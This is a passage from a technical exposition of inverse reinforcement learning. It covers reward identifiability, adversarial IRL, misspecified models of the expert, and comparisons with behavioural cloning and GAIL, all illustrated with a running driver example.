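There is one such equation for each state, and together they have exactly one solution when γ is below 1. At C, the car park can serve as the anchor. Parking earns 0 and ends the trip, so v(C) is −ln π(park | C), which is ln 3 if the driver parks on a third of visits and ln 5 if on a fifth. The other rewards follow from v(C).

But if the assumed reward for the anchor is wrong, the other recovered rewards will be wrong too. Suppose the driver parks on a third of visits, as the first row of the table predicts, but parking is really worth −1. An observer who assumes 0 will rate each road out of C too high by 1 and the road to C too low by 1. These errors cancel on the current map, but if roadworks divert the road to C, the observer predicts that 67 per cent of trips will take it, while the true share is 84 per cent.

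### Watching the expert in a second environment

Watching the driver during the diversion would show which reward the driver has, and so would watching a less patient driver with the same reward. With a discount factor of 0.5, the less patient driver would go through C on 74 per cent of trips if the reward is for driving there and 67 per cent if it is for leaving. Either observation determines v(C), leaving unknown only an amount added equally to every trip.

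In general, suppose that two experts share a reward but have different transition probabilities or discount factors. Applying the formula to each and subtracting gives

ln π₁(a | s) − ln π₂(a | s) = [v₂(s) − γ₂ Σ P₂(s′ | s, a) v₂(s′)] − [v₁(s) − γ₁ Σ P₁(s′ | s, a) v₁(s′)].

These are nk linear equations in 2n unknowns, the value of each state for each of the two experts. Cao and colleagues prove that if the two environments differ enough, the equations determine the reward up to a constant. Their condition is hard to check directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an equivalent test based on the rank of a matrix. The matrix stacks one block for each action, and each block has I − γ₁P₁ and I − γ₂P₂ side by side, where P₁ and P₂ hold the transition probabilities for that action. The two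 policies determine the reward up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1. A similar test covers three or more experts.

If the experts differ only in their discount factors, recovering the reward depends on whether their actions have sufficiently different effects. Cao and colleagues show that two discount factors are always enough for one-dimensional systems with linear dynamics and quadratic rewards. In their simulation, adding a policy with a discount factor of 0.25 to one with 0.95 recovered the true reward up to a constant. The remaining errors were about a tenth as large as with one policy. Rolland and colleagues checked 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, and all passed the test for two experts.

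When the test is applied to real data, small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can raise the rank of a matrix, so the estimated matrix may pass when the true one would fail. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a stricter test that requires a safety margin proportional to the estimation error. The observer must also find two experts who want the same thing in different conditions. Rolland and colleagues suggest that one expert may be enough if the environment changes over time and the expert adapts to each change.

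Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts is enough to recover the full reward in any problem with an exogenous variable, one that changes over time regardless of what the agent does or what else happens, such as the weather or the stock market. A driver may love sunshine, but if no route changes the weather, this preference adds the same amount to the return of every policy, so demonstrations can't reveal it. For the same reason, missing the preference does no harm until the driver gets some control over the weather they drive in, for example by choosing which days to travel.

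An observer who wants to predict behaviour in one particular new environment therefore doesn't need the full reward. Rolland and colleagues show that predictions from the known experts are reliable exactly when watching another expert in the new environment would add no information about the reward. They tested this on a grid of 100 cells with four wind directions, which gives 400 states. The agent's actions do not affect the wind. After they had used experts from four environments with different wind patterns, another expert added no information. The reward they recovered was still wrong, but it led to the optimal policy under a new wind pattern.

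Their second test used a standard model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. The model also has 400 states, and with two experts the matrix had rank 552 instead of the required 799. Yet rewards fitted to firms with volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04 also gave the optimal policy at a volatility of 0.6. When they assumed the reward was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, two experts were enough to determine all three weights exactly.

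### Narrowing the class of rewards

With a suitable restriction on the reward, a single expert can be enough. Suppose that the reward depends on the state but not on the action. The formula must then give the same reward for any two actions a and b in the same state, so

ln π(a | s) − ln π(b | s) = γ [Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) − Σ P(s′ | s, b) v(s′)].

The ratio between two action probabilities now gives the difference between the values of the places the actions lead to. At A, the driver heads for C four times as often as for B, so v(C) exceeds v(B) by ln 4. Being at C is therefore worth ln 2. This is the second reward in the table, and the observer can reach it only because the assumption rules out the first. The driver's behaviour is also consistent with a reward for the drive itself.

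The assumption of a state-only reward can also conflict with the data. Roads 1 and 2 both lead from C to B, so under a state-only reward the driver would use them equally often. In the recorded trips, the driver took one road seven times and the other once, so no state-only reward fits the data exactly.

Two states are linked if a single state can lead to either of them in one step. Cao and colleagues show that, if outcomes are certain, the policy determines a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when chains of these links join all the states. On the driver's map, A leads to both B and C, so B and C are linked. Nothing leads to A, so the policy doesn't determine its reward, but that reward only adds the same amount to every trip.

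In *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2021) use a deadline instead. Their agent has a fixed number of steps, and its reward may depend on the action but not on the time. The agent's last choice reflects only the immediate reward, while its earlier choices also reflect future rewards, so comparing early and late choices separates immediate from future rewards. Cao and colleagues extend this result to random outcomes and to tasks with a known final reward.

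This approach fails on a map like a chessboard, where every move takes the agent from a white square to a black one or back. Adding c to the reward on white squares and subtracting c/γ from it on black squares does not change the agent's behaviour. If the agent can also stand still on its starting square, and has enough time to reach every other square, its behaviour determines the reward up to a constant.

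### Guided cost learning as an adversarial network

Adversarial IRL combines a state-only reward with GAIL's training loop. It builds on *A Connection between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016), which shows that guided cost learning is equivalent to training a GAN with a special discriminator.

1. If the learner produces trajectory ζ with probability q(ζ) and the expert produces it with probability p(ζ), the best discriminator has the same form as in GAIL, D(ζ) = q(ζ) / (p(ζ) + q(ζ)).
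2. The program can compute the learner's action probabilities, because they come from its own policy. The transition probabilities appear in both p and q, so they cancel.
3. Only the expert's part is unknown, and MaxEnt IRL supplies a formula for it, exp(r(ζ)) / Z. With this formula in place of p, training the discriminator means adjusting r and Z.
4. The resulting update of r is the maximum likelihood update of MaxEnt IRL, with Z estimated, as in guided cost learning, by importance sampling from a mixture of expert and learner trajectories (here in equal parts).
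5. If the policy's reward is ln(1 − D) − ln D, it equals r(ζ) − ln Z − ln q(ζ). Its average over the learner's trajectories is the expected reward plus the entropy, minus a constant.

This discriminator still contains a usable reward when training ends. Suppose a learner takes the three routes equally often, while the driver's shares are 20, 40 and 40 per cent. The log-ratio ln(1 − D) − ln D is then −0.51 for the direct road and 0.18 for each of the others. Both values approach zero as the learner improves, as they would for an unrestricted discriminator. But the program also has ln q for each route, and adding it to the log-ratio gives ln 0.2 for the direct road and ln 0.4 for each of the others. These differ by ln 2 however good or bad the learner is.

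### Adversarial IRL

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that judging whole trajectories makes training too noisy. Their method, AIRL, judges one step at a time. With D again as the probability that a step came from the learner,

D(s, a, s′) = π(a | s) / (exp(f(s, a, s′)) + π(a | s)), where f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

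Both g and h are neural networks. The policy's reward is ln(1 − D) − ln D, which equals f − ln π, so the policy maximises f plus entropy.

With ideal training, f equals the logarithm of the expert's policy. Using f itself as the reward would give the third row of the table, which carries over badly to new environments. But when outcomes are certain, the logarithm of a soft-optimal policy equals r(s, a) + γv(s′) − v(s), which has the same form as f. The h network is included to fit the values v, so that the g network can fit the reward r.

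On the driver's map, the two steps from A require h(C) − h(B) to be ln 4, and the steps from C then require g(C) to be ln 2. Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward up to a constant if the following assumptions hold:

- the expert is soft-optimal and the discriminator is ideal;
- the true reward depends only on the state;
- every action has one certain outcome;
- chains of links join all the states.

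This result depends heavily on the second assumption. If the driver's real reward is for driving to C, AIRL still assigns it to being at C. An observer using that reward would expect the driver to take the diverted road half the time, but the driver would actually take it two thirds of the time.

Fu and colleagues tested transfer in two simulations. In the first, a point moves through a small maze to a goal, and the opening in the wall switches sides after the reward is learned. In the second, a four-legged robot learns to run with all its legs, then has to move with two of them shrunk and disabled, which requires a different gait. In each case, they used the learned reward to train a new policy in the changed environment. The table gives average scores over five runs.

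| What carries over | Maze | Disabled robot |
|---|---|---|
| AIRL, reward depends on the state only | −8.8 | 130.3 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| The policy learned by GAIL | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| The true reward | −8.5 | 315.5 |

The state-only reward was almost as good as the true one in the maze. On the disabled robot, it was far better than the alternatives but led to less than half the score of the true reward. When Fu and colleagues let the reward depend on actions too, it transferred about as badly as GAIL's policy, as one would expect if the reward had encoded the expert's policy. These results support restricting the reward to states, but both tasks suit that restriction because reaching a place and moving forward depend mostly on state. The results don't show how well AIRL would work where actions have their own costs, such as tolls or fuel.

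Cao and colleagues later found that Fu and colleagues do not specify precisely which actions the agent needs, and that on some readings their conditions are too weak. For example, if each state has only one action, the states may all be linked, but watching the agent reveals nothing about the reward. Cao and colleagues repair the theorem and extend it to random outcomes, provided that each state has at least as many independent actions as it has possible next states.

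Their repair concerns what an observer could in principle infer from the policy, and AIRL's discriminator still has trouble with random outcomes. Suppose roadworks again close road 2 on half the days. An ideal f is ln 0.8 for the road to C, whether the driver arrives to find both roads open or only one. So h must be the same in both cases, although its true value is ln 2 with both roads open and 0 with one. To fit the choices that follow, g must then be ln 2 higher on the days when road 2 is closed. The path formula leads to the same error.

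### How many demonstrations a reward needs

Identifiability concerns what an observer could recover from unlimited data. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) study how quickly the estimate improves with a limited number of demonstrations, for tasks of fixed length whose reward is a weighted sum of features. They prove that once the number of demonstrations, m, is large enough, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/m. Earlier bounds for IRL, which concerned how well the learned policy performs, shrank only in proportion to 1/√m.

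Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's measure scales the error in each combination of weights by how strongly that combination affects behaviour. For the driver's single weight, this factor is the variance of the feature, 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. After m trips, the standard error of the weight is about 1/√(0.16m), which is 0.79 for ten trips and 0.08 for a thousand. For a driver who goes through C on 99 per cent of trips, the variance is only 0.0099, so the standard error is still 0.32 after a thousand trips, even though the error on their scale is the same for both drivers.

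Some combinations of weights don't affect behaviour. If the observer uses one feature for driving to C and another for leaving it, both have the same total on every trip. More trips then give a more precise estimate of the sum of the two weights, but don't show how it divides between them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour exclude such cases by assumption, or treat all the weights that produce the same behaviour as one answer. But the division matters for transfer, because the forecasts for the diverted road and the car park depend on it.

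They also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors when outcomes are certain and the expert fits the model. When outcomes are random, matching the expert's recorded feature averages remains a convex problem, but maximising the likelihood of the recorded actions generally does not. The likelihood approach may use the data better, but nobody knows whether a practical algorithm can reach the best possible accuracy. The paper is purely theoretical, and its authors say the results still need testing in practice.

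Estimating a more flexible reward can require far more data. Belomestny and colleagues first estimate the expert's policy by behavioural cloning and then compute the least-squares reward from it. They assume only that the soft-optimal Q varies smoothly with the state. The squared error falls roughly as N^(−2β/(2β + d)), where N is the number of recorded steps, d is now the number of state variables and β measures the smoothness. A lower bound with the same exponent shows that this rate is close to the best possible.

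For a robot arm with 14 state variables and β = 2, the exponent is −2/9. Cutting the squared error to a tenth would take about 32,000 times as much data, compared with ten times as much for a linear reward. Even with unlimited data, the estimate converges to the least-squares reward. On the driver's map, it would therefore predict that 31 per cent of visitors to C park there, whether the driver enjoys arriving or leaving.

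## When the expert does not fit the model

The results on recovering rewards assume a soft-optimal expert, and people often don't behave like one. MaxEnt IRL and its causal version allow only random mistakes, which become exponentially rarer as the lost reward grows. In the causal version, an action worth 1 less than the best one is 37 per cent as common, and one worth 5 less is under 1 per cent as common. The mistakes are also independent, so a driver who takes a wrong turning today is no more likely to take it tomorrow. Researchers call this assumption noisy rationality.

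Many human mistakes are systematic rather than random. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give examples from psychology: people overvalue the near future, underestimate inertia and overestimate their control over chance. Suppose someone chooses between the same two options ten times and always picks the one whose reward is lower by 1. Under noisy rationality, the probability of this is about two in a million, so an observer who assumes this model will conclude that the person prefers the worse option.

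GAIL has no model of mistakes. It assumes only that the expert's behaviour is worth reproducing, whatever caused it.

### A habit and a false belief

Suppose the driver has no preference between the two roads out of C but took road 1 on seven of eight visits out of habit. With a feature for road 1, MaxEnt IRL gives that road a weight of ln 7, or about 1.95. GAIL learns to take road 1 on seven of eight visits. Neither result does harm while the roads are equally good. But if road 1 acquires a toll that costs the driver 1, its inferred reward is still 0.95 higher than the other road's after subtracting the toll. A planner using that reward therefore still chooses road 1 and pays a toll that gains the driver nothing. The policy GAIL learned before the toll pays it on seven of eight visits.

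Alternatively, suppose the driver strongly prefers the direct road, but on eight of the ten mornings a faulty traffic app reported it closed. From the same ten trips, MaxEnt IRL with its original feature infers that the driver likes C, with a weight of ln 2. GAIL learns a policy that goes through C on 80 per cent of trips. An observer who knew about the app would ignore those eight trips, because the driver thought the direct road was closed. The driver took the direct road on the other two trips, which suggests a preference for it over going through C.

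A good fit to the demonstrations doesn't rule out such errors. An unrestricted reward can fit any policy that gives every action some probability, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the fitted reward may not be the expert's own if the expert doesn't choose actions the way the model assumes. A restricted reward, such as one that depends only on the state, can fail to fit, and that failure can reveal a wrong assumption.

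### Separating wants from planning errors

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a pair (p, R), where R is a reward function and p is a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and mistakes. Even an observer who knows the person's whole policy π can be sure only that p(R) = π.

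Any reward can be paired with a planner that produces the policy π, because the planner might ignore the reward and always output π. Armstrong and Mindermann combine this with an earlier result about unreliable rewards to show that, without further assumptions, every policy an assistant could follow has high regret (the shortfall from the best return) under some possible reward. That regret is at least half the largest possible. Watching the person in more environments can resolve the ambiguity from shaping, but it does not necessarily help here.

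A natural response is to apply Occam's razor and prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object.

1. A short piece of code can apply the planner to the reward and obtain the policy. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Some absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that always outputs the recorded actions. Another gives a reward of 1 for each recorded action and 0 for any other, with a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward.
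3. A realistic pair also has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what counts as rational also vary between cultures. A realistic pair should therefore contain much more information than the policy does.
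4. For any pair, one can reverse the sign of the reward and replace the planner with one that reverses it back. The policy stays the same, and the program is only slightly longer.

The argument holds only if the programming language can express these operations briefly, as ordinary languages can. Armstrong and Mindermann support the third step with examples but don't prove it. Even if that step is wrong and a realistic pair is the simplest of all, its reversed version is about as simple. An observer who chose the reversed version would believe that the person wants what they are trying to avoid.

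MaxEnt IRL avoids the problem by fixing the planner in advance. The accuracy of the inferred reward then depends on how well that planner matches the expert, and the demonstrations alone are not enough to confirm the match.

The mistake can also reinforce itself when the learner influences the person. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from the purchases that the buyers really like the products.

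### Assumptions and evidence from elsewhere

People routinely judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions and propose finding a minimal set to build into the learner.

Evidence from other situations can support an assumption about the planner. Suppose a passenger offers the driver a large payment for arriving quickly. The observer now knows most of the reward, so they can attribute any remaining detours to how the driver plans. The observer can then assume the same planner for ordinary trips, as long as the driver doesn't plan more carefully when offered a large payment.

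Attempts to model people's biases and mistaken beliefs have had mixed results, according to Hong and colleagues. Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn people's biases from demonstrations of similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge. Reddy and colleagues had more success in 2018 with the narrower problem of modelling an expert's mistaken beliefs about how the environment works, which made the inferred reward more accurate. Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that an expert with a known type of irrationality can even reveal more about the reward than an optimal expert. This may be because an optimal expert shows only which action is best, while mistakes of a known kind can also show how much the alternatives are worth.

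An observer may also be able to look inside the agent. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand would beat hers, but Bob is betting confidently. Instead of folding, she calls, which means she stays in and they compare hands. Perhaps she wants money and judges from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, yet both lead her to call.

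If Alice were a computer program, we could tell the difference by reading its code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. This works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning represents that chance, and a human brain has no labelled variables.

Asking the driver is easier, but it also requires an assumption about how people answer. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values can depend on the order of the questions.

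### Which wrong models still give a useful reward

Two papers by Skalse and Abate examine what happens when an observer uses the wrong model of the expert. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) considers two standards for success. The inferred reward should have the same optimal policies as the true one or, more strictly, rank all policies in the same order. The table shows when each model guarantees this despite being wrong, given the expert's full policy.

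| Observer's model of the expert | Same optimal policies | Same ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal | Never | Never |
| Probabilities proportional to exp(αQ*) | If the expert takes the best actions most often | Only if the error is in α |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple condition known | Only if the error is in the weight on entropy |

The second row is the action-based model that Ramachandran and Amir used. Suppose three roads lead out of C, worth 3, 2 and 0 to a driver who takes them 50, 10 and 40 per cent of the time. The observer correctly infers that the first road is best but ranks the third above the second. If the first road closed, the observer would recommend the third, which is the worst.

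The causal entropy model can be wrong even about which action is best. Suppose going through C is worth 0.3 more to the driver than taking the direct road, and the driver follows the action-based model with α = 1. This driver goes through C on 57 per cent of trips. An observer using MCE IRL expects a driver with no preference to go through C on 67 per cent of trips, because two roads lead out of C. The observer therefore infers a weight of −0.39 for going through C, and wrongly concludes that the driver prefers the direct road. An error in the weight on entropy matters less, because it only rescales the inferred reward.

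### How much damage a small error can do

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, ask whether a nearly correct model of the expert gives a nearly correct reward. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, for rewards that rank all policies the same way, to 1, for rewards that rank them in reverse order. Shaping a reward or rescaling it by a positive factor does not change this distance.

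They prove that if the observer's discount factor differs at all from the expert's, no distance below 0.5 can be guaranteed. For example, suppose the map has no road 2 and the driver's only reward is 0.5 for driving to C. The driver's discount factor is 0.99, but the observer assumes 0.98. The observer may infer a reward of 98.5 for the road to C and −100 for the road out. At 0.98, going through C is worth 98.5 − 98 = 0.5, which predicts the driver's choices exactly. At the true 0.99, it is worth 98.5 − 99 = −0.5, so a planner would choose the direct road.

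The same limit applies to the transition probabilities. Suppose an expert is indifferent between a safe option with a reward of zero and an even gamble, but the observer thinks the gamble wins 51 per cent of the time. Rewards of 490 for winning and −510 for losing would explain the indifference, because they average zero at the observer's odds, but they average −10 at the true odds.

A third theorem covers small changes in the observed policy, such as those from estimating it with a limited sample. In any model where the policy changes continuously with the reward, two rewards can be far apart and still produce nearly the same behaviour. Road 1's share at C is 50.25 per cent with a preference of 0.01 for road 1, and 49.75 per cent with a preference of 0.01 for road 2.

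All three results describe the worst case. The discount example requires rewards about 200 times as large as the preference they represent, and an observer who penalises large rewards would not choose them. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the rewards may remove some of the bad cases, provided the restriction still allows the true reward. Their distance measure also ignores the size of a preference, so reversing the driver's preference of 0.01 counts as a severe error, although the driver would lose almost no reward.

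Large errors in the model remain a problem. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues, who found that a wrong assumption about the options the expert could choose from can be catastrophic. One example is the driver who thought the direct road was closed.

### When better models give better rewards

Hong and colleagues also begin with a negative result, for tasks with continuous actions. In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown parameter θ determines which end of the range has the higher reward. The expert's θ is close to 0, which favours low numbers, but the expert greatly overestimates the value of a tiny interval next to 1. If the only demonstration is the action 1, the observer infers a θ close to 1, so the error is almost as large as possible. This can happen even when the interval is so narrow that the expert's policy barely differs from the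 one the observer assumes. Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because the bias has to coincide exactly with the recorded actions.

One positive result bounds the error in the inferred reward weights. Let D be the KL divergence between the expert's policy and the policy that the observer's model predicts for the true weights, averaged over the states the expert visits. If the logarithm of each action probability is strongly concave in the weights, meaning that it curves downwards at a rate of at least c, then the expected squared error is at most 2D/c.

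1. At the true weights, the model's divergence from the expert is D. The observer chooses the weights that minimise this divergence, which cannot fall below zero. Moving from the true weights to the chosen ones therefore improves the average log-probability of the expert's actions by at most D.
2. Because of the curvature, the average log-probability at a distance d from its peak is at least cd²/2 below the peak.
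3. So cd²/2 is at most D, and d² is at most 2D/c.

At C, the unknown weight is the reward for taking road 1 instead of road 2, limited so that the model's share for road 1 stays between 10 and 90 per cent, which makes c 0.09. If the model predicts 74 per cent from the true weight but the driver takes road 1 on 80 per cent of visits, D is about 0.01 and the weight can be off by at most 0.47. The actual error is 0.34. For the driver with the habit, the true weight is 0, D is about 0.32 and the bound is 2.65. The actual error of 1.95 is within this bound, but the bound is too loose to be much use.

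The concavity condition can fail even in simple tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which moving up is best when the unknown reward is low or high, but not when it is in between.

In experiments, the error in the inferred reward rose steadily with the error in the model of the expert. Some experiments used small grids and simulated experts who were short-sighted or underestimated the risk of slipping. Others used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing pad, whose position was the unknown reward parameter. Ten people were recorded playing, and a policy was trained to imitate their combined recordings. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The estimate of the pad's position improved as the assumed model moved from near-optimal play towards the imitated human policy.

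This is encouraging, but the model improved because the researchers mixed in the policy that had generated the data. In practice, an observer doesn't know how that policy depends on the reward. The reward also had only one unknown number.

Hong and colleagues prove that D grows at most in proportion to the error in the discount factor. This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem about that factor because Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward fits the demonstrations, which excludes the large shaping terms in the earlier example. The constant of proportionality is also large. With two actions, rewards between −1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94, their bound on D is about 13, compared with 0.01 for the difference between 74 and 80 per cent. Improving the model of the expert is therefore likely to help when the reward has a few well-chosen weights, but neither paper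 offers such a guarantee for a neural network that can represent almost any reward.

### Learning from imperfect demonstrations

A learner that matches the expert's occupancy measure gets only the expert's return, but one that infers a reward can do better if the expert's mistakes are random. Suppose road 1 is worth ln 7 more than road 2, and the driver takes road 2 by mistake on one visit in eight. MaxEnt IRL infers the correct difference. A planner that maximises this reward always takes road 1 and averages about 0.24 more per visit than the driver, while GAIL makes the same mistake as often as the driver.

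If the expert's mistakes are systematic, planning makes them worse. Suppose road 2 is worth 1 more than road 1, but the driver takes road 1 on seven visits out of eight from habit. The driver and GAIL then lose 0.875 per visit on average. The planner infers that road 1 is better, always takes it, and loses 1 per visit.

Poor demonstrations affect the methods in a similar way. Suppose a novice who tosses a coin at each junction adds 20 trips to the record, taking each road out of C five times. The record now has 12 trips on road 1 and 6 on road 2. The inferred advantage of road 1 falls from ln 7 to ln 2, but a planner still chooses road 1. GAIL takes road 2 on a third of its visits to C instead of an eighth.

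Mixing experts with different aims causes problems for both methods. If one driver always takes the direct road and another always goes through C, MaxEnt IRL with the original feature, trained on equal numbers of their trips, gives C a weight of −ln 2, a mild dislike that neither driver has. GAIL goes through C half the time. Hong and colleagues note more generally that reward learning does not specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values.

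Rankings of the demonstrations can help a learner do better than the people who provided them. Suppose a passenger judges the trip on road 2 to be better than every trip on road 1. One way to use such judgements is to assume that the passenger prefers trip ζ₁ to trip ζ₂ with probability

exp(r(ζ₁)) / (exp(r(ζ₁)) + exp(r(ζ₂))).

Fitting r to the judgements gives road 2 the higher reward, even though the driver used it only once. A planner will then always take road 2.

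The learner may do better than the best demonstration. If a passenger ranks trips at 30, 40 and 50 miles per hour from worst to best, a reward that rises with speed explains the ranking, and a learner that maximises it will drive faster than 50. This may be an improvement at 55 but not at 90, and the ranking provides no evidence about either speed. The formula still assumes noisy rationality, but in the passenger's judgements instead of the driver's actions.

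A learner that receives the true reward can correct flawed demonstrations. Kadkol and Wong (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, had a large language model write simple programs to demonstrate tasks in a grid world. In one task, the agent had to find a key, unlock a door, put the key down and fetch a box, and received a reward only for completing the whole task. They divided the demonstrator's program into eight skills and replaced one or two of them with random actions. The agent still learned considerably faster with the flawed demonstrations than with none.

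One method for flawed demonstrations estimates how promising each situation is instead of copying the demonstrator's choices directly. It gives every action in a situation the same initial value, so even failed attempts provide information. Ordinary reinforcement learning then determines which actions work. MaxEnt IRL and GAIL cannot make this correction because they never observe the true reward.

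## Comparison with copying the expert's actions

Behavioural cloning needs only the recorded states and actions. MCE IRL also needs transition probabilities or a way to estimate them, and GAIL often needs millions of practice steps in the environment. The usual argument for accepting these extra requirements is that a cloned policy is fragile, because its mistakes lead it to states that the demonstrations don't cover.

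### Compounding error

A cloned policy learns from the states the expert visited. After a mistake, it may reach a state the expert never visited, where its next action is little better than a guess. This makes another mistake more likely, which can take the policy even further from the demonstrated states. Researchers call this compounding error. It has little effect on the driver's map, where every wrong turn still leads to B, but it is a serious problem for a car that has drifted towards the kerb when all the demonstrations show it in the middle of the lane.

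The classical bound on the clone's expected loss grows with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and the expert never randomises. If the clone disagrees with the expert on an average share ε of the steps in the expert's trajectories, the chance of at least one disagreement in a trajectory is at most εH. A disagreement can reduce the return by at most H, so the expected loss is at most εH². According to *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024), Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the loss can grow this fast in a task with only three states.

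With an error rate of 1 per cent over 100 steps, the bound on the loss is 100, the most reward the expert could earn. The actual loss depends on when the mistakes happen and whether the clone can recover.

| How a 1 per cent error rate arises | Expected loss out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes, each costing only one step's reward | 1 |
| Random mistakes, with no reward from the first one onwards | 37 |
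| A mistake at the first step of every trip, with no reward afterwards | 100 |
| Mistakes at every step of one trip in 100, and none on the others | at most 1 |

The quadratic growth is easier to see at lower error rates. If mistakes are random and fatal, and the error rate is 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is 4.9 over 100 steps and 18.8 over 200 steps.

### Why an unrestricted reward adds nothing

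Inferring a reward does not by itself prevent compounding error. Cloning usually looks for the policy that maximizes the total log-probability of the recorded actions. MCE IRL fitted by maximum likelihood looks for the reward whose soft-optimal policy maximizes it. If any reward is allowed, the two searches are the same. Setting every state's value to zero in the formula for compatible rewards gives r(s, a) = ln π(a | s), and any policy π that gives every action some probability is soft-optimal for that reward. If a policy rules out an action completely, MCE IRL can still approximate it as closely as one likes.

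From the driver's ten trips, both methods learn to go to C 80 per cent of the time and, once there, to take road 1 seven times in eight. The transition probabilities do not affect this result, because every next state has a value of zero. From the driver who always goes direct, neither method learns anything about what to do at C.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a version of this for the min-max form of IRL, on which both MCE IRL and GAIL are based. There, the loss for a reward is the soft value at the start minus the expert's recorded return. When r = ln π, the soft value is zero, so the loss is the negative log-probability of the recorded actions, which is the loss used in behavioral cloning. The equivalence is exact when the permitted rewards are the logarithms of a class of policies with bounded log-probabilities, even if the sample is finite and outcomes are random.

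Any advantage over cloning must therefore come from restricting the reward, from knowing how the environment works, or from practising in it.

### Where the advantage can come from

A restricted reward generalizes from familiar states to unfamiliar ones. The 22 weights that Ziebart and colleagues learned in Pittsburgh also apply at junctions that no recorded taxi visited, so a planner can use them with the map to choose a route from there.

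Cloning can also generalise if the policy has a simple form, so the choice depends on whether the expert's reward or policy is easier to describe. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare a reward with d weights to a policy with d weights, in which each action's log-probability is a weighted sum of features plus a normalising term. If each action has a certain outcome and the assumed form is right, the error in the trajectory distribution falls in proportion to d/n for both, where n is the number of demonstrations. A driver's preferences about roads may take 22 numbers to describe, even though they produce a very complicated policy covering every junction and destination. But a driver who keeps right at every fork has a simple policy that may not be soft-optimal for any reward based on road types.

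Knowing the dynamics can help even with an unrestricted reward, if the learner matches occupancy measures. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, give an example with two good states, 1 and 2, and a bad state that no action can leave. An episode has two steps and starts in either good state with equal probability. The expert's action earns 1 and leads to a good state, while the other action earns 0 and leads to the bad state. The two recorded episodes both start in state 1. One stays there for the second step, and the other moves to state 2.

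The clone in this example learns a separate rule for each step. It has no data on what to do in state 2 at the first step, so it picks one of the two actions at random with equal probability. A quarter of its episodes therefore begin with the wrong action. Each of these episodes loses 2, so the average loss over all episodes is 0.5.

A learner that knows the transition probabilities and matches the expert's occupancy measure at each step doesn't have to guess which action to take in state 2. Both actions there add the same mismatch at the first step, because the record contains neither. But the wrong action leads at the second step to the bad state, which the expert never visited, so the learner must choose the expert's action to minimize the total mismatch.

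GAIL can learn the same thing by practising. States that never occur in the demonstrations, such as a fall, get a low reward, so the policy learns to avoid the actions that lead to them. The learner has to make such mistakes before it can learn to avoid them, which is harmless in a simulator but can be dangerous on a road.

DAgger, a different remedy, has the learner act while the expert says what they would have done in each state it reaches. This directly teaches the learner to recover from its mistakes, but the expert has to be available throughout training.

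### A linear bound for GAIL

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, compared cloning and GAIL in endless tasks with discounting, where 1/(1 − γ) takes the place of the number of steps. If the average KL divergence between the expert's and the clone's action probabilities is at most ε in the states the expert visits, the clone's return falls short by at most

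2√2 · R_max · √ε / (1 − γ)²,

where R_max is the largest absolute reward. They give an example with three states in which the loss does grow with the square of 1/(1 − γ). For GAIL, they assume instead that the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures (normalised to add up to 1), or one of several similar divergences, is at most ε. The loss is then at most a constant times √ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the factor that multiplies √ε is 10,000 for cloning and 100 for GAIL, before constants.

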